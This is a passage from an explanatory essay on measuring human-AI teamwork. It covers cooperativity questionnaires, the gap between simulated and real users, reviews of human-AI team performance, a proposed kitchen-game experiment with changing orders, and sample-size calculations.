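- 94 students played Hanabi with a person, a rule-based agent and a reinforcement learning agent that had trained only with the rule-based one.
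- 182 people corrected articles with four versions of a chatbot, one of which also simplified the text without being asked.
- 133 electric-car drivers rated a Tesla trip planner, using only the Perceived Cooperativity Scale.

They checked whether answers to related statements agreed, whether scores were related to measures such as trust and perceived competence, and whether better partners scored higher. In the table, a consistency of 1 would mean that answers to the statements in a scale agreed perfectly.

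| Scale | Person | Rule-based agent | Reinforcement learning agent | Average consistency, all studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived Cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 0.93 |
| Teaming Perception: team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 0.91 |
| Teaming Perception: partner | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 0.77 |
| Teaming Perception: self | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 0.55 |

The ratings in the first three rows differ clearly between partners, but those in the last row hardly change. People rated their own contribution highly whoever they played with, so that part of the questionnaire would be a poor test of whether a better AI makes people more committed.

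After the games but before filling in the questionnaires, the players learned whether their partner was human, which may explain some of the human partners' lead. It cannot explain the gap between the two programs. But one program was a reasonable partner and the other a very weak one, and two versions of the same AI may differ much less.

Perceived cooperativity also had an average correlation of 0.74 with perceived competence. A more skilful agent could therefore get higher cooperativity ratings without being more cooperative, which is another reason to keep the planner the same in every version.

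Two of the Teaming Perception statements are about whether each partner put its own goals aside for the other. They worked badly in Hanabi, where both players always want the same thing, but they should make more sense in a kitchen where one partner has a reason to leave. Attig and colleagues recommend a small pilot study to check such statements, and further research to link the scores to objective signs of cooperation.

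### Why people have to take part

Simulated partners are useful for finding faults cheaply, but they make some of the most important ones hard to see. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 customer-service tasks, then gave the same role to 31 language models. They scored how closely each model resembled the people in its behaviour and ratings of the service. The best model scored 76.0 out of 100, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

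The simulated customers were too cooperative and gave all their information at once. When the service agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else, whereas people objected. The agent therefore succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people. Among the models tested, those with greater general ability were not reliably more realistic, though newer models may imitate people better.

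A simulated Ana who quietly adjusted when the AI abandoned the soup would hide the harm this caused. If she also announced every change of order in full, the test would not show whether the AI could notice a change from her behaviour. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) addresses a related concern about training by studying how the choice of simulated user affects an assistant's later work with people.

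People also change in response to their partner, as Ana did when she stopped passing onions. *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) argues that researchers should study how people and an AI change each other's behaviour during a project, instead of giving the AI isolated theory-of-mind tests. Researchers cannot observe this mutual change if Ana is scripted to keep passing onions.

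Such changes may take weeks to appear, but there are still few measures of long partnerships. None of Attig and colleagues' studies followed a long partnership. *Meaningful Long-Term Thought Partnerships of Minds and Machines* calls it an open question how interactions grow into partnerships, especially when success means more than task performance.

The gap has practical causes. A six-month partnership provides only one independent case, and its tasks may change so much that no single score covers them. The developer may also update the AI in the meantime. People who dislike their AI will tend to leave the study, so the remaining partnerships will look better than average. Researchers could start by giving people weekly sessions with an AI whose model stays fixed, and recording how often they check its work and rely on its promises, and who drops out.

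### Comparing the team with each partner alone

An AI that tracks joint goals might outperform one that doesn't, yet Ana might still do better by cooking alone or leaving the cooking to the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a large review, suggests that this is a real possibility. So does *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), another large review that covers a more recent and almost entirely separate set of studies.

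| | 2024 review | October 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI | 420 papers on generative AI |
| Human-AI teams compared with people alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| Human-AI teams compared with the better of the two alone | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

The differences are in Hedges' g, which is similar to Cohen's d. AI usually helped people do better, but on average the team did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The results varied a lot. In one study from the 2024 review, people classified 81 percent of bird images correctly, an AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the team and 55 percent for people alone.

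In the newer review, only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so the last row is based on much less evidence than the one above it. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the results, with only small human checks.

In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is quite different from cooking together. The newer review found better results when people and AI divided the work, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test in future experiments because such studies may differ in other ways.

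The comparison also requires a task that each partner can do alone. It cannot use Forced Coordination, but it can use a kitchen where cooperation is optional, because a researcher can also test the person and the AI separately there.

### A kitchen with a tempting order

The following new design would test the four versions of Ana's AI under the conditions where a joint goal should matter most. It uses Counter Circuit, where cooperation is optional. The numbers are invented and would need adjusting after a pilot study.

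Each person works with one version of the AI, which the researchers assign at random and don't identify. People who met several versions might carry habits from one to the next. Everyone plays 12 rounds, as follows:

1. The AI suggests who should do what, and the person accepts or changes the suggestion with one key.
2. The team starts making three onion soups. It earns 60 points if it serves all three in time, and nothing otherwise.
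3. Halfway through, one of three things happens. In four rounds, nothing changes. In four, a rush order for a salad appears, which only the AI can see. In the other four, the customer asks for tomato soup, and only the person sees the message.
4. The round continues until time runs out. Either partner can send short messages at any point.

The person doesn't know in advance which kind of round it will be. After the last round, they fill in Attig and colleagues' questionnaires.

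The AI can make the salad alone, but then the person has to make more of the soup. If the AI warns them, they can adjust their plan.

| What the AI does | Chance of finishing the soups | Average points if the salad earns 10 | Average points if the salad earns 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps working on the soups | 80% | 48 | 48 |
| Leaves without a warning | 50% | 40 | 34 |
| Gives a warning, then leaves | 70% | 52 | 46 |

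The AI should warn its partner and make the salad when the salad earns 10 points, but stay with the soups when the salad earns 4. Each value appears in two rounds, so the design does not favour an AI that sticks to every plan, and leaving without warning is never the best choice.

The test is also fair to an agent without a joint goal, because task reward alone encourages the right behaviour. All versions of the agent would need to train with partners that respond to warnings, or none could learn that a warning is useful.

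In the tomato rounds, soups already served still count, but the rest must be tomato soup. The person may send a message or just start carrying tomatoes. In training, orders would change only in the first quarter of a round, so a change halfway through would be new to every version.

The main comparison would be between the full version and the partner-model version, and the main measure would be the person's wasted steps. The researchers should choose both before collecting data, so that they cannot pick whichever result looks best. They should also record scores, recovery times and who does which job. Separate groups of people should cook without the AI, and copies of the AI should cook without people.

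### How many people and how many rounds

A common rule for comparing two groups gives the number of people needed in each:

n ≈ 16 / d²

Here d is the smallest difference worth detecting, measured in standard deviations across people. The 16 comes from rounding 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 15.7, which gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5 percent significance level.

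| Difference (d) | People per version | People for four versions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 256 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 1,600 |

Detecting a small benefit takes far more people than most studies of AI partners have had. Even detecting the 0.34 difference in how well understood people felt in the burger game would take about 140 people per version if each person played with only one version.

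Playing more rounds doesn't solve the problem. If 64 people each play 12 rounds, there are 768 results, but a skilled cook will do well in most of their rounds, and a pair that has developed a good routine will keep using it. Suppose any two rounds by the same team have a correlation of ρ. With k teams playing m rounds each, the results carry as much information about the average as this many independent rounds:

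k × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the 768 rounds give as much information as 768/6.5, or about 118, independent rounds. Even if the same 64 people played forever, their rounds would never give more information than 128 independent ones. The simplest solution is to average each person's rounds and count each person once. Extra rounds then make each average more precise without increasing the sample size.

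Results from people who play with the same copy of the AI are also not independent. Two training runs of the same design can produce agents with different habits, so if an experiment uses one copy of each version, any difference it finds might come from the training runs rather than the designs. With 64 people per version, the researchers could train eight copies of each version and have each copy play with eight people. The analysis would have to account for differences between copies, which may require more than eight.

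### Results that would count against explicit joint goals

The clearest negative result would be that people wasted no more steps with the partner-model version than with the full version, even when the order changed or the AI had a tempting alternative. That would suggest that predicting the partner is enough in this kitchen.

A difference that isn't statistically significant would not show that the versions work equally well. With 64 people per version, the margin of error is about 0.35 standard deviations (Cohen's d), so even an observed difference of zero would be compatible with a moderate benefit. With 400 per version, the margin is about 0.14. The researchers should decide in advance the smallest difference that would matter.

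Other results would count against explicit joint goals in different ways:

- If editing every copy of the goal left the AI's behaviour unchanged, the AI would not be using the goal, however well it cooked.
- If the removed version handled the new order changes just as well, ordinary training would have produced the same skill without a record.
- If the full version went on making onion soup for longer than the others, its commitment would be making it rigid.
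- If its advantage disappeared when every version acted at the same speed, the benefit would have come from timing.

If people rate the full version higher but waste no fewer steps with it, that would suggest they liked it better, but not that they coordinated better. Equal scores in the four rounds where the plan doesn't change would be little evidence either way, because a rule about when to warn a partner applies only when the plan changes.
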